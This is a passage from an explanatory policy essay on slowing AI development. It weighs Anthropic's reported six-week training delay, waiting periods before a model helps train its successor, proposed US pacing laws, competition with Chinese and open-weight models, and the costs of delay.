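Companies can also slow down voluntarily. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (how reliably a model behaves as people intend). ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by then. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

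Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that adding the delay to the AI Futures Project's forecasting model pushed back the predicted arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

The six-week delay applies to the start of one training run, while the three-day delay applies to a more dangerous AI that would come later, after a lot of other research. Anthropic did not stop that research, so its staff and agents kept improving algorithms and data and running smaller experiments. The January run can use whatever they found. If training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, six weeks of research makes that run about 24% more efficient than one started in November.

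The delay does slow Anthropic's research, because the company goes six weeks without the new model's help. The size of the loss depends on how much better the new model is at research. Suppose it would make research 5% faster than the current model does. In the 42 days of the delay, the company does work that would have taken 40 days with the new model, so it loses two days. If the new model made research twice as fast, the company would lose 21 days. On this simplified arithmetic, the AI Futures Project's result corresponds to a new model that speeds up research by about 5% to 8%.

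The answer therefore depends on a few assumptions:

- Research continues at full speed. If Anthropic had stopped all of it, the delay would be close to the full six weeks.
- The next model is only slightly better at research than the current one, which Anthropic can also keep improving after its main training run.
- The delay happens once. Repeating it for every model would add up to much more.
- Other companies do not get there first. If a rival would have built the dangerous AI sooner, a delay at Anthropic changes nothing about when it arrives.

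The second assumption is the most doubtful. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) discusses a graph from OpenAI in which gains from pretraining accelerated remarkably over about the past year. If each new pretrained model now brings a bigger improvement, postponing one delays progress by more than a few days.

Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is reasonable in commercial terms, since a company three months ahead loses half its lead by waiting six weeks, even if the wait hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives. Investors did not seem worried, as Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day.

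Another part of the announcement may slow Anthropic more. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. If those teams had 1,000 people and lost 100, research would go about 6% slower by Greenblatt's rule, or three weeks over a year. The loss would be smaller if AI already did most of the work. The reassigned staff might also speed up safety research, an effect that a forecast of capabilities leaves out.

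### Waiting before a model works on its successor

Amodei also wants a waiting period between training a much more capable model and using it to improve the next one. He suggests that a law set the period at 60 to 90 days at first and let a regulator lengthen it. Anthropic will try a 14-day version, which *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes as a small first step towards a speed limit. Amodei compares the waiting period to "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop" (quoted in Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*).

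The table compares the estimated delays. The figures for AI research and office work come from Lifland, and those for superintelligence come from Gould and Bostock. All are medians or single results from versions of one forecasting model.

| Measure | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that automates nearly all office work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
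| 60-day wait | About 2 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

A 14-day wait before each new model is used has a larger effect than a six-week pause because it applies to every model. The effect grows as progress speeds up. If AI were improving at ten times today's pace, a 14-day wait would equal 140 days of progress at today's pace. A wait can also delay superintelligence by more than its own length, because using each model later also delays its successor.

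Even so, the delays are short, because researchers keep working with the best model they already have. Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei had hoped slowing down might gain "even an extra year or two". A 60-day wait would gain about four months.

Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result is not an independent check on Lifland's. If the model overestimates how quickly AI will improve itself, all these delay estimates could be wrong. Its ranking of the measures is easier to believe, because a pause in one training run lets more of the research continue than a rule that covers every model.

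A wait and a research cap would complement each other. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, consider caps about as good as waits or slightly better, and would prefer both. A cap slows research immediately, while a wait has little effect at first but holds back a loop that is speeding up. The wait also gives people time to examine a model before it can influence its successor. A company could defeat the purpose of the wait by spending those weeks preparing the next round of research.

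### Pace limits in proposed laws

American lawmakers have started to consider limits of this kind. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies. Senator Adam Schiff's proposed MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, but this would do little to slow a software loop if the company could use the model for its own research in the meantime.

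Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. By then, at the current pace, software improvements would have cut the training compute needed for a given ability to a sixteenth. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect companies to prefer AIs to the best human researchers in 2027, so the limits could take effect after the acceleration they are meant to control.

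Lawmakers would also have to decide how to measure capability growth. METR's estimates for Anthropic varied so much with the method that a company could exceed a legal limit under one method but not another.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI better. Larsen and colleagues think this would help, but that other methods would work better. Perplexity does not reflect improvements made after pretraining, and companies could manipulate it. For example, a model that assigned almost no probability to the letter "z" would have very high perplexity on ordinary text but could still be highly capable.

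Chips and waiting times are easier to measure than capabilities, so they make better legal limits, even though they are less directly related to the danger. A regulator can count the chips a company used for research or check the date a model started work. It could then use capability tests to decide when to tighten the limits. Small errors in the tests would do less harm this way than if the law limited capabilities directly.

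In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) warns that "pacing", the popular term for slowing AI to a manageable speed, still has no agreed meaning. Leicht expects governments to try it anyway and fears that they will adopt a badly designed version if nobody has worked out a good one.

### Rivals and open-weight models

The most common objection to slowing down is that others will keep going. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full stop partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

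The gap with open-weight models is shorter. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. Counting the companies' unreleased models would make both gaps longer.

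Once a developer has published a model's weights, no one can recall them, and a cap on the developer's chips does not affect the people who download them. A rival not bound by the rules could use an open-weight model for its own research while American companies waited 90 days.

But the followers may slow down when the leaders do. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies learn from American ones by training on the output of their models and by stealing algorithms. If American models improved more slowly, there would be less to copy. We can't tell from the three-month gap how much of China's progress depends on copying, and this may be the most important unknown in the argument about rivals.

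In the Forethought analysis *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, a lead that would take China years to close. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes its research only about 1.9 times as fast, because adding chips brings diminishing returns.

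On those figures, the American company could halve its research compute and still progress about 1.3 times as fast as its Chinese rival. The 15% cap would cut its research compute to less than a quarter, making it about 10% slower than a Chinese rival that did not slow down. If the company began some months ahead, it could stay ahead for a while at that pace, but not for many years. Parrack's argument would also be weaker if China pooled its chips in one project while American companies kept theirs separate, or if China got many more chips despite export controls.

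Parrack adds that a careful company may lose less time than it seems to. OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to accidents that led to forced pauses and a cancelled release. A lead is also worth little if spies can steal it overnight, and slower development would leave more time to secure it.

Lifland and Amodei disagree mostly about how long it would take to make AI safe. Amodei believes the risks can be very small with the right choices, and mentions international agreements only briefly. Lifland thinks learning to build superintelligence safely would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China will last. If Lifland is right, an American slowdown can only give the United States time to negotiate with China, and a plan that depends on staying ahead will fail because China will catch up before the safety problem is solved.

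### Abuse of power and lost benefits

Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules for slowing AI research could let a government hold back every company except a favourite. The favourite would gain a lead in AI and in political influence, which is one of the dangers the rules are supposed to reduce. The power to stop workloads could also help a government silence a company that had criticised it.

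A uniform rule, such as a 15% cap on every leading company with published and audited figures, leaves less room for favouritism than a power to decide case by case which model is too dangerous. Officials will still have to make some judgements, for example about whether a project counts as safety research. The law could require them to give their reasons in public and allow companies to appeal to a court. Emergency stops would need to take effect before any appeal was heard, so the law could make them expire after a few days unless a judge extended them.

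Slowing AI also delays any benefits it would bring. If AI would have led to a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year, a one-year delay means that 100,000 people die whom the treatment would have saved. Neither Amodei nor Chan and colleagues treat this loss as small.

What people would lose from a slowdown depends on which activity is slowed. A ban on using AI would take away benefits people already have. A cap on capabilities research would free chips for other uses. In Larsen and Dean's example of a slower company, the share of chips serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. More doctors and scientists could then use existing models. Future treatments would still come later, but a two-month delay in AI research should delay a drug by at most about two months, and by less if the drug is waiting for a clinical trial anyway.
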